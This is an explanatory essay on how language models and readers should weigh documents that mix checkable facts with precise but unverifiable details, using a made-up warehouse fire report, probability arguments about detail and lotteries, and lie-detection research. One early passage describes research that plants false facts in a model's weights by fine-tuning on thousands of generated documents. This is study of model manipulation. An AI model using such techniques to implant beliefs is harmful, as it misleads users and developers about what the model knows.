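# How Language Models Should Weigh Documents Full of Precise but Unverifiable Detail

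## Documents that mix checkable facts with uncheckable detail

Many documents mix facts that readers can look up with precise details that they can't check. A news report may give a building's address, which anyone can find on a map, along with the minute an alarm rang inside it. Witness statements, leaked memos, intelligence reports and opinion polls also mix the two. The uncheckable details are often the most newsworthy part, so readers can't just skip them and have to decide how much to believe them.

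Historians and intelligence analysts have long had to make that decision. Language models now have to make it too, because people ask them to summarise files, search the web and draw conclusions from what they find. If a model gets it wrong, the mistake ends up in the answer, and the person who asked may never see the document.

### How language models receive documents

A language model produces text by calculating which words are likely to come next, using a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust these weights in training by running the model over huge quantities of text. A document can reach a model in training, where it changes the weights, or in the context, the text the model works from when it answers. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) calls knowledge in the weights "parametric"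 and knowledge that arrives with the question "contextual".

Documents enter a model's context when a user pastes in an email or uploads a file, or through retrieval, in which software searches the web or another collection and adds what it finds before the model answers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls files, search results and the output of software tools "conversational inputs". Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgement about them, for example by trusting a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and by being sceptical of unreliable websites. A document from a source with no reputation, good or bad, is harder to judge than either of these.

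A claim learned in training carries less trace of its source than a claim read in the prompt. Researchers can plant a false fact in a model's weights by generating thousands of articles and textbook passages that take the fact for granted, then fine-tuning the model (training it further) on them. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did this with 10,000 documents per fact in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, where "believe" means only that a model behaves as if the fact were true. The resulting models mostly used the fact as their own knowledge. When an ordinary small model instead accepted a false fact from its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. This difference matters for provenance, the record of where a document came from and who handled it, because a model may no longer be able to link a claim in its weights to a source. *Believe It or Not* (2025)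 reports related experiments in which the apparent credibility of the training documents had little effect on how well a model learned the false fact, while consistency and direct repetition had more.

### The warehouse report

Suppose the following report arrives with nothing to show who wrote it. The company, street and people are made up for this example.

> Fire broke out last night at the Orvale Storage warehouse, 18 Tannery Road, in heavy rain. The alarm sounded at 03:17. The building held 412 drums (inspection file FS-2281). The night guard, Martin Keele, said, "The east door was already hot."

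In the example, the reader lives in another town and has a company register, a street map and the weather service's records. These sources show that Orvale Storage exists, that its warehouse is at that address and that heavy rain fell that night. They contain nothing about the report's other details. The fire itself isn't counted as a detail because the whole report depends on it.

| Detail | Precise? | What this reader can check it against | Result |
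|---|---|---|---|
| Orvale Storage | Yes | Company register | True |
| 18 Tannery Road | Yes | Street map | True |
| Heavy rain that night | No | Weather records | True |
| Alarm at 03:17 | Yes | Nothing | Unknown |
| 412 drums | Yes | Nothing | Unknown |
| Inspection file FS-2281 | Yes | Nothing | Unknown |
| The guard's name | Yes | Nothing | Unknown |
| The guard's remark | Yes | Nothing | Unknown |

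A detail is *precise* when it picks one value out of many possible ones. For example, 03:17 picks out one of the 1,440 minutes in a day, while "at night" covers several hundred. Anyone can see precision from the wording alone, but whether a detail is *verifiable* also depends on the reader. It is verifiable if a given reader, with the means at hand, could check it against something other than the document, and *verified* once somebody has checked it and found it true. A detail is *unverifiable* for a reader who has no such means, though the warehouse manager might be able to check most of the five details in a few minutes. Precision is no sign that anyone has checked a detail, since a reader may be able to verify heavy rain but not the more precise 03:17.

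A detail is *fabricated* if the writer made it up, with no observation or source behind it. It can still be true by luck, for example if a forger picks a common surname for the guard and it happens to be the right one. *False precision* is a milder fault, in which a detail is more exact than the writer's knowledge or method could support. If the guard remembered the alarm going off at about a quarter past three and the writer turned that into 03:17, the minute has false precision, but the guard and the alarm were real.

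A detail can be true even if the reader can't verify it. If the alarm log in the guard's office has an entry for 03:17, then the alarm rang at 03:17, whether or not a reader in another town can see the log. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) gives a real example. The celebrity news site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death in 2009 nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. For most of that hour, an ordinary reader had a true report and little to check it against.

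Unverifiable statements are also common, even in text that contains few known falsehoods. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had language models write encyclopedia articles from their weights alone. They then split the articles into individual claims and had another model compare each claim with Wikipedia. For one OpenAI model, gpt-5-mini, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims on subjects that Wikipedia covers and refuted only 1.2%. Wikipedia neither supported nor refuted the remaining 30.5%. Sorting every claim into "true" or "false" would have meant judging nearly a third of them without enough evidence. It would be equally wrong to assume that the unsettled claims are as sound as the settled ones, because they probably concern more obscure matters, where a model has had less to learn from.

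Even researchers who use separate labels for fabricated and unverifiable claims can define them in ways that overlap. *WorldReasoner* (2026) tests whether models forecast events with valid reasoning, and its human reviewers could reject an event as "fabricated" or as "unverifiable". "Unverifiable" covers events that public sources can neither confirm nor refute, but "fabricated" covers events that no credible source confirms as well as events that did not occur as described. The 412 drums would fit either label, though only "fabricated" implies that the writer made something up.

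### Two errors

A reader may believe the five uncheckable details because they are exact. If a neighbour then passes on the guard's name, a Martin Keele who has never worked at the warehouse may start getting angry telephone calls. But if the parents next door dismiss the whole report because nobody outside the company can confirm those five details, they may let their children play along the fence where the drums are.

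A real case of the first error occurred in American politics in August 2026. An unknown firm called Median Strategies published polls with invented percentages for real races between real candidates. One poll showed Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, about 12 points ahead of a challenger. According to *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026), Bass's campaign shared the figures as evidence that it was "gaining momentum" and deleted the post after the firm admitted that they were fake. AAPOR (2026), the American pollsters' professional association, stated that nobody had answered any survey questions. Another of the firm's polls showed Francesca Hong 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Crowley won by half a point, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*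 (2026). The invented lead matched a wider view that Hong was the favourite, which probably made it more believable.

*The New York Times* and the polling site FiftyPlusOne handled the same polls well. Both kept the polls out of their databases because basic information was missing, such as who ran the firm, and because the firm did not answer when asked. They did not need to show that the numbers were false. Mary Radcliffe, who runs research at FiftyPlusOne, told Peoples and colleagues that such screening can fail, since the firm might have come up with plausible answers.

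Chatbots have made the first error too. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team put two blog posts and two fake papers online about "bixonimania", an eye condition they had invented. The papers thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and at least one said that the entire paper was made up. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that by April, Microsoft's Copilot was still describing bixonimania as a relatively rare condition and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data shape a model's answers, but some of the chatbots may well have found the papers by searching, since a few months is a short time for a new training run. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that models that can spot impossible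 statistics in isolation still credit them when weighing several sources.

The second error showed up in January 2026, after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Hours later, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, suggested that any such claims probably came from misinformation. The event was too recent to be in the training data, but the companies advertise web search for such cases. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT two days after the capture, it searched and answered correctly. The systems that failed could have checked the claim, but instead they treated a gap in their stored knowledge as evidence against it.

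Some models make a subtler form of this error when they judge news. Lai gave four models genuine articles, with no way to look anything up, and asked whether they were real or fake. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly calling articles fake was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment stories than for hard news, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no comparable gap. In a sample of the mistakes, Lai found models treating claims about private life as inherently unverifiable and counting that against the story. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports a related problem in formal fact-checking, where models chose "refutes" too often on AVeriTeC, a benchmark whose answer labels include "not enough evidence".

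People also tend to err towards doubt. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, cite earlier findings that people doubt true news more than they believe false news, and that teaching general doubt can lower belief in accurate information without making anyone better at telling the two apart. They measure discernment as the gap between a person's average believability ratings for true claims and for false ones, on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who rates true claims at 5 and false claims at 3 has a gap of 2. If a warning about misinformation lowers those ratings to 4 and 2, the gap is still 2, and the person has only developed blanket scepticism, which is lower trust in sound and unsound evidence alike. Selective discernment would lower the rating for false claims and leave the rating for true claims at 5.

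### Likelihood ratios

How much a detail should change a reader's belief in a claim depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the detail is if the claim is true than if it is false. The warehouse report gives the time of the alarm to the minute, which may be evidence that its writer had seen the alarm log. Suppose that 80 out of 100 writers who had seen the log would give the minute, and that 40 out of 100 who had not seen it would make one up. The ratio is 80 to 40, or 2. A reader who had thought the claim as likely as not, at odds of 1 to 1, should now put the odds at 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%.

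Easy text generation raises the second of those numbers. In January 2026 Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, received a "confidential" paper from a supposed Uber employee. Its 18 pages, full of charts and formulas, described a system for scoring how desperate delivery drivers were. Its claims resembled real episodes in the industry's past, such as Uber's use of its Greyball tool to evade regulators. The paper fooled Newton until Google's Gemini identified the source's employee badge as an AI-generated image and a former ridesharing engineer pointed out mistakes in the paper. Software can now produce such a paper in minutes and such a badge in seconds. In *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, Newton explains that for most of a career in journalism, such a document would have seemed highly credible because of the time it must have taken to put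 together.

In the warehouse example, the same change might raise the 40 to 80. The ratio would then be 1, and the exact minute would give the reader no reason to believe or doubt that the writer had seen the log. The minute would count against the writer only if the ratio fell below 1, meaning that people who had not seen the log were more likely to give an exact minute than people who had.

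## What a precise detail is worth as evidence

A short calculation shows that precision makes a detail little more believable when only one source gives it, but much more believable when a second source independently gives the same detail. This reconciles two sound arguments that seem to conflict. One is that every detail gives a story another way to be wrong, so a detailed story deserves less belief than a vague one. The other is that people are right to believe a newspaper when it prints a winning lottery number, even though that number was one of a million possibilities.

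### The cost of each added detail

According to the conjunction rule of probability, two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone. "The alarm rang at 03:17 and the building held 412 drums" is therefore no more probable than "The alarm rang at 03:17". The same rule applies when a writer replaces a vague statement with a precise one. An alarm that rang at 03:17 also rang at night, so "The alarm rang at 03:17" can't be more probable than "The alarm rang at night".

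Each added detail gives a report another chance to be wrong. Suppose that each of the five uncheckable details in the warehouse report has a 0.9 probability of being true, independently of the others. The probability that all five are true is then 0.9^5, or about 0.59. In practice, the details are often linked, because a writer who copied the time correctly from a log probably copied the number of drums correctly too. Such links can raise the probability that all five are true, but never above 0.9.

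People often break the conjunction rule when the extra detail suits the story. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a philosophy student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

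| Version of the question | People | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more probable? | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate both, with "bank teller" changed to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Which would you bet on to win $10? | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate both | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

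When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda only "a 31-year-old woman", almost everybody followed the rule. The whole statement had felt more likely to the students because feminism matched what they had read about Linda, not simply because it was more detailed.

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake at a conference in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a lawyer can exploit the same tendency by guessing at a motive or a method. Each guess may make the case more coherent and so more convincing, even though it can only make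 the case less probable.

Psychologists disagree about how often such answers are really errors. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018) titled their paper *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*. The forecasting result has a fairly innocent explanation. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, and those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't thought of. They should still have given the suspension alone at least as high a probability, but nobody asked them about it. This defence is weaker for Linda, because most of the students saw both statements side by side.

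*Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) concludes from these experiments that readers should feel each added detail as a burden on the story and ask, one detail at a time, how anyone knows it. Its main targets are futurists who describe coming wars and technologies in elaborate detail. There is rarely a good answer for their details, because nobody has observed the future. There may be one for a detail in a report about the past, such as the time of an event, because someone may have looked at a clock when it happened.

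### The lottery number in the newspaper

The lottery argument comes from a dispute about miracles. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued that testimony loses force as the event it describes becomes more unusual. Richard Price, a minister who also worked on probability, replied that an event's improbability does not by itself make a witness less able to report it truthfully. *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (Earman, 1993) illustrates Price's reply with a newspaper report that ticket 11,423 has won a lottery. Adding tickets to the lottery makes a win for 11,423 less likely, but it doesn't make readers more doubtful of the report.

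Hume's argument runs into difficulty with a lottery that has a million tickets and is reported by a newspaper that prints the wrong number once in 10,000 draws. Before the draw, each ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so the newspaper is 100 times as likely to make a mistake as a given ticket is to win. A reader who simply compared the two probabilities would reject the report, and every other lottery result, even though the newspaper is right 9,999 times out of 10,000.

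The comparison is wrong because it sets the chance of any mistake against the chance of one particular number. To print 11,423 wrongly, the newspaper has to make a mistake, and that mistake has to produce 11,423 rather than some other wrong number. If all wrong numbers are equally likely, this is extremely rare.

### One source

The same reasoning works for any precise detail. Suppose a detail has *n* possible values, all equally likely before anyone reports it. A source gives the right value with probability *r*. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the other *n* − 1 values. For the warehouse alarm, *n* is 1,440 if every minute of the day is equally likely.

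A report of 03:17 can come about in two ways:

- The alarm did ring at 03:17, which has a probability of 1/*n*, and the source got it right, which has a probability of *r*. Multiplying these gives *r*/*n*.
- The alarm rang at some other minute, which has a probability of (*n* − 1)/*n*. The source got it wrong, which has a probability of 1 − *r*, and the error fell on 03:17, which has a probability of 1/(*n* − 1). Multiplying these gives (1 − *r*)/*n*.

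The two results add up to 1/*n*. The share that comes from correct reports is *r*/*n* divided by 1/*n*, which is *r*. So once the source has said that the alarm rang at 03:17, the probability that it rang then is the probability that the source is right, regardless of the number of possible values.

Likelihood ratios give the same answer. A report of 03:17 is (*n* − 1)*r*/(1 − *r*) times more probable if the alarm rang at that minute than if it didn't. This ratio grows with *n*, so a more precise report is stronger evidence for the value it names. But the odds on that value before the report were 1 to *n* − 1, which shrink at the same rate. With *r* at 0.5 and 1,000 possible values, the report multiplies odds of 1 to 999 by 999, which makes them even.

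The two arguments are consistent because they make different comparisons. The conjunction rule compares two statements given the same evidence. After reading that the alarm rang at 03:17, a reader should still think "at night" at least as probable as "03:17". The lottery argument compares the probability of one statement before and after a report. The same reader may have given 03:17 a probability of one in 1,440 before reading the report and 50% afterwards.

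In practice, *r* often falls as a detail becomes more precise, because exact values are harder to know. A guard might be right about the hour 95% of the time but the minute only 30% of the time. A reader should then give the reported hour a probability of 95% and the reported minute 30%. The minute gets a lower probability because the guard is less likely to know it, and the fact that a day has 1,440 minutes doesn't lower it further.

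### Two sources

Now suppose that a second source, such as a neighbour who heard the alarm, also gives the time as 03:17. If the neighbour is as reliable as the first source and neither got the time from the other or from a shared origin, the odds that 03:17 is right are

(*n* − 1)*r*² / (1 − *r*)² to 1.

With two sources, the number of possible values does affect the odds. Sources that both know the time will agree however many values there are, but sources that are both wrong agree only if they give the same wrong value, which becomes less likely as the number of values grows. When each source is right half the time, agreement on one of 10 possible values gives odds of 9 to 1 that the value is correct, and agreement on one of 1,000 gives odds of 999 to 1.

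The calculation is very sensitive to copying. Let *s* be the probability that the second source simply repeated the first. The odds after the two agree become

*r*(*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*) / ((1 − *r*)(*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1))) to 1.

In the top half, the first source is right and the second either copies it or is right independently. In the bottom half, the first source is wrong and the second either copies the mistake or happens to make the same one. The table gives the results when *r* is 0.5.

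| Possible values | One source | Two independent sources agree | Two sources agree, with a 20% chance of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 to 1 | 999 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 to 1 | 999,999 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

With a 20% chance of copying, the odds never rise above 3 to 1, however precise the detail is. Even a 1% chance of copying lowers the odds from 999 to 1 to about 48 to 1. A reader with two matching reports will therefore usually learn more by finding out where each came from than by getting the time to the second.

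The philosopher Aviezer Tucker applies similar reasoning to intelligence work in *From Unreliable Sources*. In his example, an officer wants a seven-digit code that a source can't remember, so the officer asks for the first seven-digit number that comes to mind. The source names one and warns that it could be anything. A second, independent source goes through the same exchange and names the same number. The probability of a match by chance is one in ten million. Tucker concludes that the two unreliable sources have produced reliable knowledge, once the officer has ruled out other explanations, such as both sources naming a familiar taxi company's phone number.

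The example works only if the sources have some real memory of the code. If both people were picking digits at random, a match would be very unlikely, but the matching number would be no more likely than any other to be the code. A very faint memory can be enough. Suppose each source would get the code right once in a thousand attempts. Either answer alone would almost certainly be wrong, but if the two match, the formula for independent sources gives odds of about 10 to 1 that they are right.

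Agreement on a vague claim is worth much less than agreement on a precise one. Tucker calculates that if sources guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, it takes at least seven of them before the chance that they all give a particular answer falls below 1%. Intelligence officers ask for so much detail partly because it gives a second source something distinctive to match.

### When errors favour some values

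So far the calculation has assumed that a wrong report is equally likely to name any of the wrong values. Real mistakes and inventions are less even. Let *p* be the probability of a value before anyone reports it, and let *q* be the probability that a wrong report names that value when it is false. The odds that a single report is right are then

*pr* / ((1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*q*) to 1.

For a detail with many possible values, the odds that the reported value is correct are roughly *r*/(1 − *r*) multiplied by *p*/*q*, where *r* is the probability that the source reports such details correctly, *p* is how often the value occurs in the world, and *q* is how often it occurs in wrong reports. The result depends on whether the value is more common in the world or in wrong reports.

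People who make things up may prefer values that sound typical, so two of them can choose the same name without ever having met. Suppose that 1,000 names are equally likely for the night guard, but that one wrong report in 100 uses the name Martin Keele. If *r* is 0.5, a single report of that name has odds of about 1 to 10 of being correct. Two independent reports of it have odds of 10 to 1, compared with 999 to 1 when errors are spread evenly.

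A common name isn't suspicious just because forgers use it. If one guard in 50 is called Smith and one wrong report in 50 names Smith, the two effects nearly cancel out, and a single report is about as credible as its source. A match between two sources is weaker evidence when the name is Smith than when it is rarer, because both could easily have named Smith by accident. If each source is right half the time (*r* = 0.5), the odds that a match on Smith is correct are about 50 to 1.

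Honest mistakes also favour some values. Earman notes that a newspaper printing the wrong lottery number has most likely swapped two digits or miscopied one. Suppose each number has only four likely misprints, each with the same probability, and a misprint is as likely in one direction as in the other. A single newspaper's number is still right with probability *r*. But if two newspapers that are each right half the time print the same number, the odds that it is right are only 4 to 1, even if the lottery sold a million tickets. The strength of a match as evidence depends on how many different mistakes the sources might have made.

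A motive can favour one value much more strongly. Price imagined a group of people betting that a particular number would be drawn first in a lottery. If someone who knew about the bet told them that number had been drawn, they would hesitate to believe it, but they would readily believe a stranger who knew nothing about the bet. The number is equally improbable in both cases, but the person who knows about the bet has a reason to name it even if it wasn't drawn.

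The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later calculated probabilities for this kind of case. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten announces that number 79 has come out of an urn holding 1,000 numbers. If the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the probability that 79 really came out is 90%. But if the witness has bet on 79 and would name it in one false report out of nine, the probability falls to 7.5%. Even if the witness would always tell the truth when 79 did come out, the probability would be only about 8%.

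Hume's view is more plausible when a report can be wrong in only one way. Laplace also considered an urn with 999 black balls and one white one. If the same witness announces a white ball, the probability that it was white is less than 1%, because nearly every ball is black and a black ball can be misreported only as "white". Whether reports of miracles are more like the urn or the lottery depends on the case, and philosophers still disagree about how much of Hume's argument is sound. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, answers Earman's severe criticism of the argument.

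Agreement between sources is also weaker evidence when they share a motive. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its intelligence service, Mossad, relied on Maronite Christian sources who said that Lebanese people would welcome Israeli troops as liberators. Tucker points out that the losing side in a civil war has an interest in drawing in a foreign army. Several people with this interest could have independently given the same false assurance. Agreement is stronger evidence when a statement goes against the sources' interests, because they are less likely to have invented it separately.

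### When invention costs nothing

The value of *r* may depend on how easy it is to invent details. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay commented that someone who accuses a member of their group of bad behaviour seems more truthful if they can give a time and a place. Each of those details makes the full accusation less probable than a vaguer one, but the details may also be evidence that the accuser was there.

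In the earlier warehouse example, 80 of the 100 writers who had seen the alarm log gave the minute, and 40 of the 100 who hadn't seen it made one up. If everyone who had seen the log copied it correctly, *r* is 67%. (An inventor will very occasionally hit on the right minute by luck, but this is rare enough to ignore.)

In these conditions, leaving out the exact time is also informative. Only 20 of the 80 writers who leave it out have seen the log, so the probability that any one of them saw it is 25%.

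Once software leads 80 of the uninformed writers to supply a minute, *r* falls to 50%. Omitting the minute also stops being evidence that a writer is uninformed, since 20 writers in each group now omit it.

The larger danger may be that more uninformed people write when writing takes little effort. Suppose there are 900 of them instead of 100, and 80% still invent a minute. The 80 correct reports are now mixed with 720 invented ones, and *r* drops to 10%. Each person who saw the log is as well informed as before, but a reader who can't tell the writers apart should expect nine out of ten exact times to be wrong.

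Matching details can still be good evidence. If two independent reports from this pool give the same minute, and people who invent a time are equally likely to pick any minute of the day, the odds are about 18 to 1 that the time is right. But both conditions are harder to rely on when details are easy to invent, because one person can use the same software to produce both reports, or two people can use software that tends to choose the same minutes.

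### How people respond to detail

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that people treat detail as evidence of knowledge. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, Bell and Loftus (1988) had participants read a civil case about a car accident involving a pedestrian. Eyewitnesses for the two sides gave conflicting accounts, and the experiment varied how detailed each account was. The relative amount of detail influenced how credible the witnesses seemed and how participants divided the blame. Treating detail as evidence could be reasonable, since a witness with a better view of an accident may well be able to say more about it.

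Being swayed by details that have nothing to do with the question is harder to justify. In another experiment by Bell and Loftus, published in 1989, one version of a witness's testimony mentioned "a few store items", while another named them as Milk Duds and Diet Pepsi. The brand of drink doesn't help jurors decide whether the witness identified the right person, but Bell and Loftus found that such trivial details could influence mock jurors, an effect they called "trivial persuasion".

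Not every study finds this effect. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* reports that four 1994 studies by Bell and Jones found no statistically significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty. This may be because people take trivial details as a sign of a good memory more than of an honest character. The two are separate, since an honest witness can still pick out the wrong person.

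Trivial detail can mislead even as a sign of a good memory. In a 1981 study by Wells and Leippe, which Psychology and Society also describes, people who correctly identified a culprit were less accurate about peripheral details than people who did not. Perhaps those who identified the culprit had spent more time looking at the face and less at everything else. If this holds in real cases, a witness's accurate memory of the Milk Duds and the Diet Pepsi could even count slightly against their identification of the culprit.

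Exact numbers can also be persuasive. *Show Me the Numbers* (Jerez-Fernández, Angulo and Oppenheimer, 2014) found that people take precision as a sign of confidence. In ordinary conversation this is often sensible, because someone who has counted the drums will say "412", while someone who has only glanced at them will say "about 400". The inference fails with a writer who has learned that exact numbers are convincing, because typing 412 takes no more effort or knowledge than typing 400.

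Tucker suggests that analysts' own successes can lead them to trust detail. They often reach sound conclusions when several independent sources give the same detailed account. Over time, they may associate detail with truth and forget that they were right because the sources agreed. A single source with a vivid imagination can then deceive them.

Tucker's main example is Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi defector to Germany code-named "Curveball". Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, he gave German intelligence a very detailed account of mobile weapons laboratories. The account was false, but German and American intelligence services came to believe it, partly because it was so elaborate.

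Tucker argues that a lone source's story should become less believable as it becomes more detailed, because a detailed story is less probable. The lottery calculation shows that this isn't always so, since someone inventing a detailed story also has more versions to choose from and is less likely to pick any particular one. Tucker's argument holds when the details make a story less plausible without making an inventor much less likely to tell it. That may well be true of the mobile laboratories. Tucker considers them far less probable than the simpler claim that Iraq had banned weapons somewhere, and an inventor might easily choose such a dramatic story. The detail would have been very valuable if a second, independent witness had described the same laboratories, but there was none.

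## Which details can be checked, and by whom

Whether a detail can be verified depends on when someone tries to check it, as well as on who they are. Only the company can check the time of the warehouse alarm today, but if investigators publish the alarm log next year, a reader in another town can check it too.

Almost any detail could in principle be checked against some record, witness or physical trace, but that doesn't help a reader who can't get at the evidence. The table sorts the details of the warehouse report by who could check them on the morning after the fire and what might change later.

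| Detail | Who could check it the next morning | What might change later |
|---|---|---|
| Orvale Storage, 18 Tannery Road, heavy rain | Anyone with a search tool | Little |
| Alarm at 03:17 | The company, from the alarm log | Investigators may publish the log, or the system may overwrite it |
| 412 drums | The company, from its stock list | Investigators may count the remains |
| Inspection file FS-2281 | The inspectors, and perhaps the company | The public may obtain the file through a records request |
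| The guard's name | The company and the guard's colleagues | A court or a newspaper may name the guard |
| The guard's remark | The guard and whoever heard it | Memories fade |

If nobody recorded the guard's remark, its exact wording may soon be impossible for anyone to check. The guard's claim could still be checkable, because a fire that heated the east door may have left marks on it.

Some details become public knowledge only after a long delay. Lai mentions the *National Enquirer*'s story about the American politician John Edwards's extramarital affair, which the mainstream press at first declined to pursue. When the story came out, a few people close to Edwards could have said whether it was true, but an ordinary reader could not.

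Evidence also disappears. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied 39,186 posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to verify in January and February 2026. By August, 11.5% of the posts had been deleted, hidden or taken down.

Even a verified detail can go out of date. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about fast-changing facts and examined the cases where the official answer was wrong. In 76% of those cases, the answer had changed since it was recorded.

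### Why liars may avoid checkable details

The verifiability approach, a method of lie detection developed by the psychologists Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher, is based on the idea that the details liars leave out may be informative if they expect someone to check their story. Liars need detail to sound truthful, but any detail that an investigator can check may expose them, so they can give details that nobody can check instead. Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues (2021), in *The verifiability approach to deception detection*, give the example of someone who claims to have been in a park, where a passing rabbit startled them and they dropped their last Marlboro Light on the wet grass. The story is vivid and names a brand, but an investigator would have nothing to follow up.

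To apply the method, a coder marks every detail in a statement about what the person saw, heard or did, and where and when it happened. The coder then counts a detail as verifiable if it concerns something the person did with an identifiable companion, something an identifiable witness saw, or something that left a record, such as a card payment or camera footage. For example, a student's claim that they ordered a sandwich at a campus cafeteria is verifiable because the time and place would be enough to trace the person at the counter. The coder doesn't trace anyone and only counts the details that somebody could check. The method relies on the prediction that truth tellers will give more of them.

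In the original study, *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies by Examining the Verifiability of Details* (2014), Nahari, Vrij and Fisher asked 38 people to write true or false statements about what they had been doing for the past 30 minutes. The number of verifiable details correctly classified 79% of the writers as liars or truth tellers, compared with 71% for the ratio of verifiable to unverifiable details and 63% for the total number of details. Liars gave fewer verifiable details than truth tellers but just as many unverifiable ones.

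The same team, Nahari, Vrij and Fisher, then used a more realistic design in *The verifiability approach*. They collected statements from 44 people who had committed a mock crime and 43 who had not, and warned half of them that an investigator would look for checkable details. Among those warned, truth tellers gave an average of 17.9 verifiable details and liars gave 7.0. The difference was 1.14 times the typical spread of scores within each group (*d* = 1.14), which is very large for a single sign of lying.

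Verschuere and colleagues repeated the part of this experiment that included the warning, using 72 participants in Amsterdam. The liars stole a statistics exam from a mailbox and copied it, while the truth tellers went about their normal business on campus. Everyone then wrote a statement claiming to have done nothing unusual.

| Average number of details | Truth tellers | Liars | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
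| Verifiable | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.50 |
| Unverifiable | 17.6 | 13.8 | 0.38 |
| All | 24.8 | 17.6 | 0.80 |

Truth tellers again gave more verifiable details, but the effect (*d* = 0.50) was less than half the original size. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen truth teller would give more verifiable details than a randomly chosen liar about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The total number of details separated the two groups better than the number of verifiable details did. Verschuere and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the earlier experiment and found the same pattern, with a *d* of 1.56 for all details. Sorting details into verifiable and unverifiable may therefore add little to counting them all, although the 38-person study found the opposite.

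The effect may have been smaller in Amsterdam partly because participants had to account for only 15 minutes instead of 30. Effects also often shrink when an independent team repeats an experiment. Verschuere and colleagues cite a review of 13 published reports on the method, each with at least one of the method's three inventors as an author.

Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also found moderate effects. *The Verifiability Approach* (Palena, Caso and colleagues, 2021) combined 20 results from 1,532 people and found a *g* (a version of *d* adjusted for small samples) of 0.42 for verifiable details. Unverifiable details did not distinguish liars from truth tellers. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* (2021) combined 28 results and found a *d* of 0.49. The two figures are close, but both analyses drew on the same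 small field and probably shared many experiments, so neither independently confirms the other.

The second meta-analysis also found that the effect was larger when the statement was a suspect's alibi and smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible. The latter is a problem in practice, since real liars usually have a strong incentive.

### From suspects to documents

These results don't transfer easily to documents that arrive in an inbox or a search result. The participants wrote their statements, but they were accounting for their own recent movements. In the Amsterdam experiment they were also suspects in a theft, and the experimenters had told them an interviewer would check their details. Even so, only 46% thought a check was likely. A leaked memo's anonymous author has less to fear, because readers who find a false detail won't know whom to blame.

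Checkable details are also easier to add to a document than to an alibi. A student who has spent the last fifteen minutes stealing an exam can report few innocent activities that a witness could confirm. But someone who knew nothing about a fire could have copied the warehouse's name, its address and the weather from public sources. The experiments can't show whether such details support the rest of the report, because they counted checkable details without testing whether any were true.

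There is no obvious standard for how many checkable details a document should contain. The experiments compared people who had the same task and the same amount of time to describe, whereas a genuine report of a warehouse fire might contain three checkable details or thirty, depending on its length and author. The experiments also defined "checkable" broadly, counting card payments and camera footage that the police might obtain but an ordinary reader could not.

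The research gives readers a reason not to hold uncheckable details against a document. Liars and truth tellers both gave plenty of them, and neither meta-analysis found that liars gave reliably more. These experiments don't support distrusting the warehouse report because it includes the guard's name and the number of drums.

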